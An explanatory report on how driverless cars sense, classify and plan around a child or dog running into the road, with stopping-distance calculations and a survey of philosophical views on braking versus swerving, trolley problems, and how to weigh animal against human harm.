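# Programming driverless cars to trade off harms to children, animals and others

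## What does a driverless car do between seeing something and braking?

When a child or a dog runs out from between two parked cars, a driverless car's software has a second or so before a collision to find the figure in the sensor data, estimate what it is and where it is heading, and determine how hard to brake and whether to steer. Engineers wrote or trained that software long beforehand, so any priority it gives to a child over a dog, or to a pedestrian over a passenger, results from something they did or didn't do.

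Driverless cars already carry the public. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has passed 200 million miles without a human driver, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo has published fairly full accounts of how its system works, but because it is describing its own product, they are more useful for learning what the parts are than how well they perform.

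A driverless car is driven by an automated driving system (ADS). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for these vehicles, defines an ADS as the hardware and software that can together do the entire driving task, on a sustained basis, within stated conditions of place, weather and time of day. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The Commission separates functions that run over milliseconds, such as braking for a hazard that has just emerged, from functions that run over seconds, such as choosing a lane. The case of the small figure involves both, because the software set the car's speed along the row of parked cars some seconds before anything moved.

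### What the sensors measure

The sixth-generation system that Waymo (2024) announced has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radar units, with overlapping views out to 500 metres.

A camera records light from the scene, as an eye does. It captures the colour and fine detail that software needs to read a traffic light or tell fur from a jacket, but a single image does not measure distance directly. Darkness, glare and dirt on the lens all make the image worse.

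Lidar sends out its own light as laser pulses and times the reflections. A pulse that returns after 133 billionths of a second has reflected off something 20 metres away. Many such measurements make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of surfaces that shows their size, shape and distance. Waymo (2026) uses lidar to separate small objects such as pedestrians from larger ones nearby, day and night.

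Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is generally coarser, but it measures speed directly, because the echo from a moving object comes back at a slightly different frequency. Rain, fog and snow also affect it less. Waymo (2021) gives the example of a deer that dashes out of a bush onto the road.

A parked van blocks all of these sensors. At first the evidence for the small figure may be a smudge of pixels and a few lidar points in the gap between two bumpers. Software combines the data from the different sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion, and assigns higher confidence to a detection when the sensors agree. Disagreement is also useful, since a stop sign in the camera images is probably a reflection if the lidar shows a shop window in the same place. Tesla relies on cameras alone, so its cars lack this cross-check. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to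 self-driving* (2026) reports Waymo's case against that approach and treats the dispute as unsettled.

### From points and pixels to a moving object

Detection means finding that something is there and where it is. A neural network, trained on many scenes in which people have marked the objects, draws a box around each possible object and gives it a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strong the evidence is that the object is real. The software discards any possible object that scores below a chosen cut-off, called the detection threshold.

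Classification labels the detected object, normally by assigning a probability to each possible label. The small figure might get 0.50 for animal, 0.45 for pedestrian and 0.05 for something else (invented numbers). A designer can pass only the most likely label to the later stages, or pass all the probabilities. In this example, the first design would treat the figure as an animal even though it is almost as likely to be a child.

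Detection and classification can fail separately. A system may locate an object accurately but label it wrongly, and it does not need a label to brake for a solid object in its lane.

Both steps are repeated for every new frame of sensor data, many times a second, and tracking links the results. The software predicts where the figure should be in the next frame from its last position and speed, looks for a detection near that spot, and uses any difference to correct its estimate. A child running at 3 metres a second moves 30 centimetres between frames at ten frames a second, so two or three frames give a rough heading. One label also often becomes more probable as more of the body comes into view. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that combines data across sensors and over time, and outputs a list of objects. Tracking can also continue when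 an object is out of sight. When a car disappears behind a truck, for example, Waymo's software can keep it in memory before attempting to merge.

Waiting for more frames buys certainty and costs distance. At 50 km/h a car covers 1.4 metres every tenth of a second.

### Prediction, planning and the brake command

The next stage predicts where everything nearby may go, which Waymo says can mean hundreds of objects on a busy street. For the small figure, it might make several predictions, each with a probability: the figure runs straight across, stops suddenly or turns back. The label affects these predictions because dogs and children move differently.

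Then the planner, the part of the software that compares possible paths and speeds, draws up candidates: hold speed, brake gently, brake fully, brake and steer left. A cost function gives each one a number and the planner picks the lowest. In outline,

$$C(a) = \sum_s P(s)\, c(a, s)$$

where $a$ is a candidate, $s$ is one of the situations the car may be in (a child who keeps running, a dog that stops, nothing there at all), $P(s)$ is the probability of that situation, and $c(a,s)$ is the cost of doing $a$ if $s$ turns out to be the true one. The cost lumps together things with no common unit, such as hitting somebody, throwing passengers against their belts, crossing into the oncoming lane and arriving late. Engineers supply the common unit by choosing weights, and how to put a number on an injury is a large subject in itself.

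*The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018), by the philosopher and policy researcher Heather Roff, describes a fuller version of this mathematics, the partially observable Markov decision process. In Roff's account, the software never has the true state of the street, only a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. It picks an action, takes in new observations, updates the belief and picks again, each time weighing both immediate and later consequences but discounting the later ones. Exact solutions are often too slow to compute, so engineers use approximations that don't guarantee the best choice. Roff expected driverless cars to make growing use of this model. Learned networks now handle much of the computation, but the car still chooses repeatedly under uncertainty, so it makes no single decision about the small figure. It may start to slow on weak evidence and brake fully two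 frames later.

In Waymo's cars, a separate layer of software checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Finally, the computer sends a brake command, an electronic signal that an actuator turns into force on the brakes. In June 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed measuring the official stopping distance of driverless cars without pedals from the moment the ADS sends that signal, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*. Sensing, labelling and planning all happen before that point, so a car could meet the stopping-distance standard and still hit the small figure because its software sent the command half a second too late.

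Some newer systems do not have these separate stages. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Any detection or planning is spread through the network's learned numbers. Tesla replaced its older code with such a network, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's research model EMMA also goes from camera data to objects and planned paths in one model. Waymo trains the parts of the system in its cars together as one connected network, but has that network produce an explicit list of objects for the checking layer to use. In a pure end-to-end network, nobody can point to the place where a dog gets a label or a planning penalty, and any priorities the network has must come from its training.

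### How automatic emergency braking differs

Most people will encounter this technology in a more limited form, as automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars with human drivers. According to NHTSA's definition, quoted in Fleet Maintenance's *NHTSA finalizes emergency braking rule for cars and light trucks*, AEB detects that a crash is imminent and applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is already braking.

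AEB runs a short version of the same chain. Much depends on the time to collision, which in the simplest case is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the object is 15 metres away and the gap is closing at 10 metres a second, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. Unlike AEB, an ADS also controls how fast the car drives past a row of parked cars and how much room it leaves them.

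NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets the US standard for AEB and includes a test very close to the guiding example. Two dummy vehicles stand a metre apart beside the car's path, a pedestrian mannequin crosses from behind them, and the car must not touch the mannequin. Pedestrian AEB must operate at speeds above 10 and below 73 km/h. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031.

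A mistake has different consequences depending on whether a human is driving. When AEB misses the small figure, the driver may still brake, and when it brakes for nothing, it interrupts someone who may have been driving well. That gives its designers a reason to let it act late and only on strong evidence. A miss is worse for an ADS because it has no driver to fall back on. But an ADS also has milder responses that AEB lacks, such as easing off the accelerator on weak evidence, long before hard braking would make sense.

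### Missed objects against false braking

With a low detection threshold, the software keeps weak, half-hidden candidates, so it reports more of the real children and dogs to the planner, but also more shadows. A high threshold filters out the shadows but also misses some of the children. Changing a given detector's threshold can't reduce both missed objects and false detections, because the scores of faint real objects overlap with those of convincing false ones.

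False braking would be frequent if designers ignored it, since most of the time there is nothing in the road. A detector that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 passes an hour. If one pass in 10,000 produced a false detection and the car braked for each, it would brake for nothing three or four times an hour. Tracking filters out false detections that vanish in the next frame, but it does little about those that persist, such as the shadow of a bridge.

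Where the threshold belongs depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a real figure is there, $M$ the cost of failing to brake for it, and $F$ the cost of braking hard for nothing. Braking is the better bet when $pM > (1-p)F$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If engineers count a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake at any probability above 1 per cent. They cannot count a false alarm as harmless, because a driver behind may not stop in time. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* lists truckers' complaints that the shadow of an overpass or guardrails on a curve set off AEB. It also describes an NHTSA investigation into certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane with no obstacle ahead.

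The US standard therefore contains two tests for false braking. In one, a flat steel object lies in the road, and in the other, the car drives between two vehicles outside its path, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, a supplier of test equipment. NHTSA concedes that two scenarios cannot cover everything.

Carmakers think the standard will make false braking worse. Their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that one version of the hidden-pedestrian test gives the car 0.35 seconds to respond, which is too fast for a human driver behind to react. It also argued that current systems, if made sensitive enough to pass, would detect obstacles that don't exist. NHTSA called such objections largely speculative. It accepted that current cars sometimes brake falsely, but said nobody had produced data showing that the standard would increase this. It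 said any increase would be an engineering failure rather than something the standard requires.

NHTSA was right about the missing data. But the trade-off is not speculative, because it follows from applying a threshold to any fixed detector. The agency was in effect counting on better detectors, whose scores for children and shadows would overlap less. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", which supports the carmakers' position.

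### Where a moral choice can enter

Engineers can build a moral priority into this chain by choosing which labels to define, how the planner scores outcomes, and how cautiously the car drives before anything appears.

If the car can label objects only as vehicle, cyclist, pedestrian or other obstacle, the planner cannot treat a dog differently from a cardboard box, or a child differently from an adult, whatever weights anyone writes into it. The European Commission's open-ended list of things an automated driving system may have to detect includes pedestrians, wheelchair users, debris and lost cargo, but does not name animals. Adding a label for dogs would allow the planner to treat them differently, but the car could then mislabel a child as a dog.

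Scoring is the obvious place to trade off harm to a child against harm to a dog. Suppose the engineers set $M$ at 99 times $F$ for a child and only 4 times $F$ for a dog. The car would then brake hard once the chance of a child reached 1 per cent, or the chance of a dog reached 20 per cent. Giving both the same weight is also a choice. In the earlier example, with its invented probabilities, the figure is 45 per cent likely to be a pedestrian. The dog's weight makes no difference to the braking there, because the chance of a child is enough on its own.

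A driverless car can drive cautiously before a person or animal appears, without having to classify or score them. In the 2021 account of its system, Waymo wrote that its software "does not outdrive what it can see", and gave the example of slowing for a blind curve on a narrow road. The European Commission requires an ADS to anticipate pedestrians and cyclists who may be hidden from view. Driving more slowly past parked cars adds a few seconds to passengers' trips on every such street, and it gives a child and a dog the same extra margin even if the software never tells them apart.

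## When does a car have to choose between harms?

A driverless car that meets a small figure in the road usually does not have to choose between harms. It should brake, whether the figure is a child or a dog. It has to choose only when braking or swerving would put somebody else at risk, and that is much more likely if the car is going too fast to stop comfortably.

### How far a car travels before it stops

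A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while they slow it:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ is the delay before braking starts, and $a$ is the deceleration, meaning how much speed the car loses each second. In this example, a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) on a dry road brakes at 7 m/s², after a delay of 0.3 seconds for the software or 1.5 seconds for a human driver. These assumed figures are rounded for illustration, and real delays and brakes vary.

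The driverless car covers 4 metres before the brakes act and 13 metres while braking, so it stops in about 17 metres. The human driver covers 20 metres before the brakes act and stops in about 33 metres.

Now suppose the figure appears 15 metres ahead. The speed at which the car reaches it is

$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(15 - vt)}$$

as long as braking has started and the car hasn't already stopped. The driverless car hits the figure at about 11 mph. The human driver gets there after 1.1 seconds, before braking at all, and hits it at 30 mph. The same sums for a car at 20 mph give a very different result.

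| | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching a figure 15 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car at 30 mph | 17 m | 11 mph |
| Human driver at 30 mph | 33 m | 30 mph |
| Driverless car at 20 mph | 8 m | stops about 7 m short |
| Human driver at 20 mph | 19 m | 17 mph |

Driving at 20 mph instead of 30 adds less than four seconds for every 100 metres of parked cars, and in this case it prevents the collision. If the software in the 30 mph car waits another 0.2 seconds for clearer evidence, the car hits the figure at 18 mph instead of 11.

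A pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with impact speed. A study by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, quoted by the philosopher Rebecca Davnall in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), found that the risk at 50 km/h (31 mph) was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

No useful speed is perfectly safe. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich points out in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* that a car going faster than walking pace cannot always avoid a child who runs out at the last second. People won't accept cars that drive at walking pace, so whoever sets the car's speed has already accepted some risk to children in exchange for shorter journeys.

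### When braking hard endangers someone else

When a dog runs out from behind a parked van, braking hard only jolts the passengers and delays them by a few seconds, provided they are wearing seat belts and the road behind the car is empty. The software should not release the brakes as soon as it identifies the dog, because the owner or a child may be running after it, still hidden by the van.

A human driver following one second behind, also at 30 mph, would run into the back of the driverless car at about 22 mph, given the assumed 1.5-second delay and equally good brakes. To leave that driver just enough room to stop, the driverless car would have to limit its braking to about 4.5 m/s². Its stopping distance would then grow from 17 metres to 24, and it would hit the figure at 20 mph instead of 11.

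Gentler braking spares the people in both cars a collision, but the car then hits the child or dog nearly twice as fast as it would under full braking. Full braking is clearly right for a child, who has no bodywork or seat belt for protection. For a dog it is much less clear, and the answer depends on how much risk to people is justified to save a dog's life.

Davnall thinks the danger from behind is smaller than people expect, because the boot and rear bodywork absorb some of the impact and both vehicles are travelling at about the same speed when the braking begins. The second point is weakened by the driver's reaction time, during which the car in front is already slowing. This delay produces the 22 mph difference in speed in the example. If two cars of equal weight collided, each would change speed by about half that, which belted passengers would normally survive, but a lorry would hit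 the car much harder. Davnall accepts that whiplash can be severe and notes that the law generally blames the following driver for keeping too short a gap, although the passengers in front can get hurt whoever is to blame.

Davnall's own hard case is a tarpaulin that blows into the road while a large truck is tailgating the car. The car should brake less sharply and run over the tarpaulin if only the outcome matters. But that requires software that can decide which objects are worth hitting, and a manufacturer would install the same software in every car of that model. She worries that these cars would sometimes hit something that mattered. The problem is worse with a dog, because software that brakes less for dogs will also brake less for any child it labels as a dog.

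Hard braking can injure passengers even when no vehicle is following. Braking at 7 m/s² is about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, so a passenger standing in a driverless shuttle would need a horizontal force of about 70 per cent of their weight to stay in place. An unbelted passenger keeps moving until they hit something. Software can allow for this by driving more slowly whenever somebody is standing or unbelted.

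On a slippery road where the tyres allow braking at only 4 m/s², the driverless car needs about 27 metres to stop from 30 mph, and the driver behind needs more room too. The tyres also have less grip for steering, which limits how sharply the car can swerve.

### Braking against swerving

Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's project, said in 2016 that the answer to these dilemmas is almost always to "slam on the brakes". Davnall tries to prove this. She considers a well-maintained car that will hit one object if it brakes in a straight line and a different one if it swerves while braking, where neither object is a vehicle. She concludes that the car should always brake in a straight line.

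Davnall argues that because most of the danger comes from the car's motion, the best way to reduce it is to lose as much speed as possible before the impact. Only the tyres can slow or turn the car, and they can exert only so much force on the road before they start to slide. Davnall compares this limit to a budget that braking and steering have to share. A car that swerves while braking as hard as it can will exceed the limit and skid. If the software eases the brakes to avoid a skid, any collision will happen at a higher speed.

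A skid can also become a spin, and the car may then hit something sideways, without the protection of its crumple zone. Davnall cites figures from D. C. Richards on drivers' risk of death. When the crash changes the car's speed by 30 mph, the risk is 3 per cent in a frontal impact and 25 per cent in an impact on the driver's side. At 40 mph, the risks are 17 and 85 per cent. The figures don't isolate crashes in which somebody swerved for an animal, but they show how much more dangerous a swerve to save a dog can become for the people in the car if it ends in a spin.

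Swerving could still be right if the object ahead mattered far more than the one to the side. Davnall replies that the car would need to detect this, and usually can't. Its sensors scan a crowd from the side, so two people on the pavement may hide a third. A frail older person there may be more likely to die if hit than several young adults in the road. Children who have run into the road may jump back towards the kerb and into the path of the swerve. A grass verge may conceal a ditch. Some of this information could come from databases or street cameras, but collecting it would mean monitoring everybody near a road. Braking in a straight line is therefore a controlled manoeuvre with the lowest available impact speed, while the outcome of swerving is uncertain.

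This is a strong case for braking as the default, but "always" goes too far. Davnall treats the braking and steering forces as if they simply add up. They act at right angles, so the load on the tyres is the square root of the sum of their squares, and a little steering uses up less braking than her account suggests. If the tyres can manage 7 m/s² in any direction, spending 3 m/s² on steering still leaves

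$$\sqrt{7^2 - 3^2} \approx 6.3 \text{ m/s}^2$$

for braking. In the 15-metre example, the car would arrive at 14 mph instead of 11, but about 1.8 metres to one side of its original line. That is enough to miss a small figure standing in the middle of its path. A real car would manage somewhat less, because it takes time to start turning.

Whether the sidestep helps depends on what is around the car. On a street lined with parked cars, moving 1.8 metres to one side would take the car into a parked car or the oncoming lane. The figure may also be moving. At 3 metres a second it would cover about 4 metres in the same time, so the car could steer straight into it. Davnall's point about missing information still holds after her physics is corrected, and on a crowded street it probably matters more than the physics.

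At higher speeds, a car needs less distance to swerve around an obstacle than to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance a car travels as it moves a given amount sideways grows only in proportion to speed. At 60 mph, the driverless car needs about 59 metres to stop. If it used all its grip to steer, it could in principle shift 2 metres sideways within about 28 metres. But it would still be doing 60 mph and moving sideways at 12 mph, with no grip left for braking. Davnall calls such a swerve "absurdly risky". She is probably right about most roads, though she infers the risk from the mechanics of tyres and gives no crash rates for swerving cars.

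Her conclusion applies to a single car, and she admits that an oncoming truck in the car's own lane is a harder case. Braking does little to reduce the force of a head-on collision with something much heavier. If the truck is far enough away and the kerb is low, it may be safer to mount the pavement and then stop. Even then, she argues, braking first helps, because a slower car can turn more sharply and the truck driver has more time to correct.

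Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues on moral grounds for a similar rule, that a car should not swerve if doing so puts other people at risk. In one of his cases, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One runs across and clears the car's lane in time, five follow too late, and the last stays on the pavement. The car can't stop. If it stays in its lane, it hits the five, and if it swerves either way, it hits one person.

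Swerving onto the pavement seems wrong to Lawlor, even though it would save four lives overall. He explains this with the idea of a safe space, such as a pavement or traffic island, where people are entitled not to expect cars. He tentatively extends the same protection to the runner who has got clear of the lane. If cars swerved to minimise deaths, a group of people who stepped into the road could shift their danger onto someone who had been careful.

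Lawlor does not base the rule on blame, because a strong wind might have blown the people into the road and the car could not reliably tell. The rule requires only a map of where cars belong, which the software already has.

The philosophers Lawlor and Davnall disagree about whether a car should swerve when the space beside it is empty. Lawlor thinks it obviously should if it won't hit anyone else. Davnall advises against swerving even on a straight road with flat verges and no other people, because of hidden bumps and uneven grip. Lawlor seems right about a gentle move into a lane that the sensors have been monitoring for several seconds, and Davnall about a sharp turn onto unknown ground. To avoid a dog, then, the car may shift slightly into a clear lane but should not mount a pavement where someone is standing.

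### Does the trolley problem help?

Many people first met the ethics of driverless cars through the trolley problem. In its best-known case, a runaway trolley will kill five people on the track unless a bystander diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may divert it, but that it would be wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, even though that too would kill one person to save five. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is the problem of explaining why these two judgements differ. Writers on driverless cars often present only a single dilemma, such as a car that must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

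Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the trolley problem is a poor model of a crash. A bystander has seconds to decide, while engineers set the car's priorities long beforehand, so they can't use lack of time as an excuse. The trolley problem also leaves out who caused the danger and who owes a duty to whom. Most importantly, the bystander knows what each option will do, while a car's software has only probabilities. They hold that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about certain outcomes.

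*Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) raises the further difficulty that a car unable to avoid a collision may not have enough control left to choose between victims. If its systems have failed, it can't choose. If they are working and it is moving slowly, it may be able to choose, but hitting a wall would probably only injure the passenger, while hitting a pedestrian might kill the pedestrian. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, it may not have time to do anything useful. Himmelreich presents this as a worry about engineering limits and doesn't claim to have shown that such cases are impossible.

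Roff, who described the car's task as a series of decisions under uncertainty, objects that learning software could not work out the right answer to a trolley case by itself. Engineers would have to train it on hundreds or thousands of versions of the case and specify the right response in each. They would need to know the answer before training, and philosophers still disagree about it.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) accepts much of this but still defends the comparison. He points out that physicists use the ideal gas law, although no gas is ideal, because the simplified case isolates a relationship that holds approximately in real gases. He thinks trolley cases can do the same for morality. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person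 and saving many. If reducing total harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do it. Keeling expects most people to reject that conclusion, and if they are right, the difference between killing people and letting them die must matter too.

Keeling's answer on uncertainty starts from the standard rule for choosing under risk, which matches the planner's cost function except that it scores outcomes by how good they are instead of how costly. He argues that the rule needs a value for each outcome, and that comparing cases where the outcomes are certain is a reasonable way to find those values. For example, to weigh a 5 per cent chance of injuring a passenger against a 60 per cent chance of killing a dog (invented numbers), a planner needs a measure of how bad each harm would be if it happened.

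Keeling is right about that, but his point leaves out much of the difficulty. People may reasonably object more to a large risk concentrated on one person than to the same total risk spread over thousands, and a ranking of outcomes that are certain cannot settle whether they should. Himmelreich cites the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who concluded that none of the principles drawn from four decades of trolley cases can handle ordinary risk. Keeling rejects algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return a verdict, because a real car would not know for certain how many people were involved. He defends designers' use of the cases to work out which considerations should count.

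Lawlor's argument against swerving is an example of that use. He compares the case of the seven adults with a trolley on a three-way track, and asks why sending the trolley down a side track seems acceptable but driving onto the pavement does not. The comparison leads him to the idea of safe spaces, and then to a rule that an engineer could write. Nyholm has also softened his position. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), he says the comparison is at least indirectly useful, because listing the differences helps to show what matters in real crashes.

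The critics' better point is that ordinary driving deserves more attention. Himmelreich builds on a proposal by the researcher Noah Goodall to treat the subject as risk management, and applies it to everyday situations such as a crosswalk with a poor view. One person driving past it a little fast has little effect on the total number of injuries, but a speed set by engineers applies to every car with that software at every such crosswalk. More recent technical work has also moved in this direction. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) places the trolley debates in an early phase of the field and calls for cars that anticipate ethical problems in everyday traffic. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that a planner which trades only its own car's safety against speed may fail to account for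 the safety of everyone else on the road.

Even a car's position in its lane can trade harm to some road users against harm to others. A car that keeps half a metre further from a row of parked vehicles gets an earlier view into the gaps, and a child or dog running out has further to go before reaching its path. But the car also passes half a metre closer to oncoming cyclists. If this added one collision with a cyclist every ten million miles, it would add 20 over the 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. The engineers would have to decide how many collisions with children, and how many with dogs, the extra half metre must prevent to justify those 20.

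## How much risk to people is it right to accept to spare a dog?

When a dog runs out and another driver is following closely, engineers can't decide how hard the car should brake without some view of how a dog's death compares with harm to a person. Philosophers and researchers have defended three broad views. One gives people absolute priority. The other two allow some risk to people to protect animals and mostly agree about dogs, although they start from very different ideas of what people owe to animals.

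### Three views of a dog's life

Under strict priority, any human interest in safety outranks any interest of an animal. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took roughly this position in 2017, when it put human life above animal life in unavoidable collisions. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) compared that rule with public opinion. Strict priority means that engineers don't have to put a number on a dog's life, and that no bereaved family will learn that a car put their relative at risk for an animal.

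Others think that animals count, but less than people do. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, call this the logical choice, given how differently people already treat different species. They describe a car that must either almost certainly kill a dog or take a 5 per cent risk of injuring a person. They don't say what the software should do, but they think a score for each species would help, because it would let a planner accept a minor risk to a person to save an animal's life. They also suspect the public would accept a car that favoured pets over game or birds. This report calls their position the discount view.

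The philosopher Peter Singer has long defended a third view, equal consideration of interests. If a cut hurts a dog as much as it would hurt a person, the two pains matter equally, and species is no more relevant than race or sex. This does not make all lives equally valuable, because a person may have a stronger interest in living than a dog has, for instance if death would cut short the person's plans. But the dog's pain still counts in full, and a dog with a crushed pelvis may take hours or days to die.

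Someone who holds this view can add that manufacturers of driverless cars lack an excuse that human drivers have, which is that they often can't react in time to an animal. The only sure way for human drivers to spare animals is to drive much less or much more slowly. A car that can detect a dog early and brake within a fraction of a second can spare many animals with little risk to people, and a manufacturer that doesn't use this ability has chosen not to. Also, if the first generation of driverless cars is programmed to treat animals as carelessly as human drivers do, that may become the accepted standard and be hard to change later.

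### A bruise, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death

Suppose braking hard will save a dog's life but will certainly bruise a passenger's shoulder under the seat belt. A car that followed strict priority for people literally would hit the dog. Few people would want a human driver to do that. A defender could restrict the priority to serious injuries and deaths, which seems sensible, but would then be conceding that an animal's life can outweigh some harm to a person.

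Suppose that braking hard will save the dog but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody dies. Giving people priority only when the harm to them is serious doesn't help here, because death is a serious harm.

| | Dog's death against a bruise | Dog's death against a 1 in 100,000 chance of a human death |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Hit the dog | Hit the dog |
| Discount view | Accept the bruise | Accept the risk if a dog's death is more than 1/100,000 as bad as a person's |
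| Equal consideration | Accept the bruise | Accept the risk unless a person's interest in living is at least 100,000 times as strong as a dog's |

The entries in the right-hand column come from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the extra chance that a person dies if the car brakes hard, $q$ the amount by which hard braking raises the dog's chance of surviving, and $w$ the badness of a dog's death as a fraction of the badness of a person's. Leaving lesser injuries aside, hard braking is worth the risk when

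$$p < q\,w$$

In the test case hard braking is certain to save the dog, so $q$ is 1 and $w$ only has to exceed 1/100,000.

A 1 in 100,000 risk of death is about the risk of driving 1,000 miles in the United States, where there is roughly one death for every 100 million miles driven. People accept that risk to go on holiday. But if a manufacturer's cars meet this situation 100,000 times, they will save 100,000 dogs and kill one person on average, with about a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one. Someone who believes in strict priority will ask the manufacturer to imagine explaining the policy to the family of a person it killed.

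The challenge is fair, but it applies equally to every other decision that trades safety for something else. Suppose a city allows a speed that saves each passenger three seconds on a certain street and adds a one in a billion chance that somebody dies. If that is acceptable, three seconds of travel matter at least as much as the added risk. Under strict priority, that same risk matters more than a dog's life. So three seconds of travel must also matter more than a dog's life, and the car shouldn't even slow down for the dog.

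A defender could avoid this conclusion by ranking human safety first, the dog second and journey time last. But then saving time could never justify any risk to people, and cars would have to drive at walking pace. The defender could instead refuse to compare journey time with the safety of dogs. That may work for a person reflecting on values, but software that slows the car for a dog is trading time for the dog's safety, whether or not anyone has thought about the comparison.

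Strict priority therefore works better for collisions in which either a person or an animal is very likely to die than for small risks. The discount view and equal consideration both work for small risks, and in the two test cases they lead to the same choice unless someone thinks a dog's death hardly matters. A person's interest in living may well be many times stronger than a dog's, but it is hard to see what would make it 100,000 times stronger.

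Equal consideration and the discount view can lead to different choices about injuries. Suppose gentle braking will certainly break a dog's leg, while hard braking will spare the dog but carry a 50 per cent chance of breaking a passenger's leg. If the two breaks hurt equally and have equally bad consequences, equal consideration favours hard braking, since a certain injury is worse than a 50 per cent chance of a similar one. The discount view would favour it only if a dog's injury counted for more than half as much as a person's. In practice the consequences would differ, since the person might lose weeks of work and the dog might have no owner to take it to a vet.

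Smaller and more numerous animals are a problem for equal consideration in particular. On Christmas Island, millions of crabs cross the roads during their seasonal migration, and a short drive may crush hundreds. Crabs are less likely than dogs to feel pain, but if there is a fair chance that they do, equal consideration seems to require a car to refuse the trip because so many would be crushed. Few people would buy such a car, so it would save few crabs. Someone committed to equal consideration could accept this and ask manufacturers to start with animals that cars can easily identify and avoid, such as dogs.

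### What the views mean for braking with a car behind

In the earlier example, a figure is 15 metres ahead and a human driver is following one second behind. Suppose the figure is certainly a dog, that full braking raises its chance of surviving by 40 percentage points over gentler braking, and that the collision from behind has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. These numbers are invented. Full braking is then worth the risk only if a dog's death is more than 1/4,000 as bad as a person's.

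If the road behind is empty, the risk to people from braking fully might fall to 1 in 10 million. Braking fully would then be justified if a dog's life were worth at least one four-millionth as much as a person's, so anyone who gives a dog's life any noticeable weight should want the car to do it. Whether there is a vehicle behind affects the answer far more than a modest disagreement about the value of dogs.

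It also matters who bears the risk. Passengers chose to travel and could choose a car that brakes hard for animals. The driver behind has made no such choice, although he could have left a longer gap. A cyclist beside the car has neither chosen the risk nor helped to create it. The formula gives risks to all three the same weight, so it is a poor guide to swerving, which moves danger from the dog onto people who were safe. Lawlor's argument for protecting those in a safe space is much stronger when the car would endanger them to spare an animal.

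A dog's death usually harms people too. Its owner may grieve for years, and a child may see it happen. So even someone who gives the animal itself no weight has a reason to accept bruising a person to spare a family's pet, though perhaps not to spare a stray.

### Should a child count for more than an adult?

The philosopher Patrick Lin describes a car that can swerve left and kill an eight-year-old girl or swerve right and kill an eighty-year-old grandmother. Going straight would kill both, so it seems the car should swerve one way or the other.

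Many people would save the girl. She has nearly all her life ahead of her, while the grandmother has already had a long one and might well insist on saving the girl herself. Lin takes these reasons seriously but points out that the code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers commits members to treat people fairly and not to discriminate by age, among other things. Choosing at random would respect that commitment, but it means choosing between two lives without considering any reasons. Refusing to choose means going straight and killing an extra person, which looks even worse if the car would hit ten people.

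The argument for sparing the girl is that she would lose more years of life. If she can expect 75 more years and the grandmother 10, a planner that minimised lost years of life would treat the girl's death as 7.5 times as bad as the grandmother's. Some survey evidence suggests that people think this way. Sütfeld and colleagues cite a study by Olof Johansson-Stenman and Peter Martinsson, who asked people to choose between road-safety measures that would save different numbers of people of different ages. Life-years saved explained the answers better than lives saved.

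Counting the years of life at stake would favour women over men and rich people over poor people, because women and rich people live longer on average. It would also favour healthy people over many disabled people. Supporters of counting years may not want these results. A designer could count age and ignore everything else that predicts a long life, but would then need a reason other than the number of years at stake.

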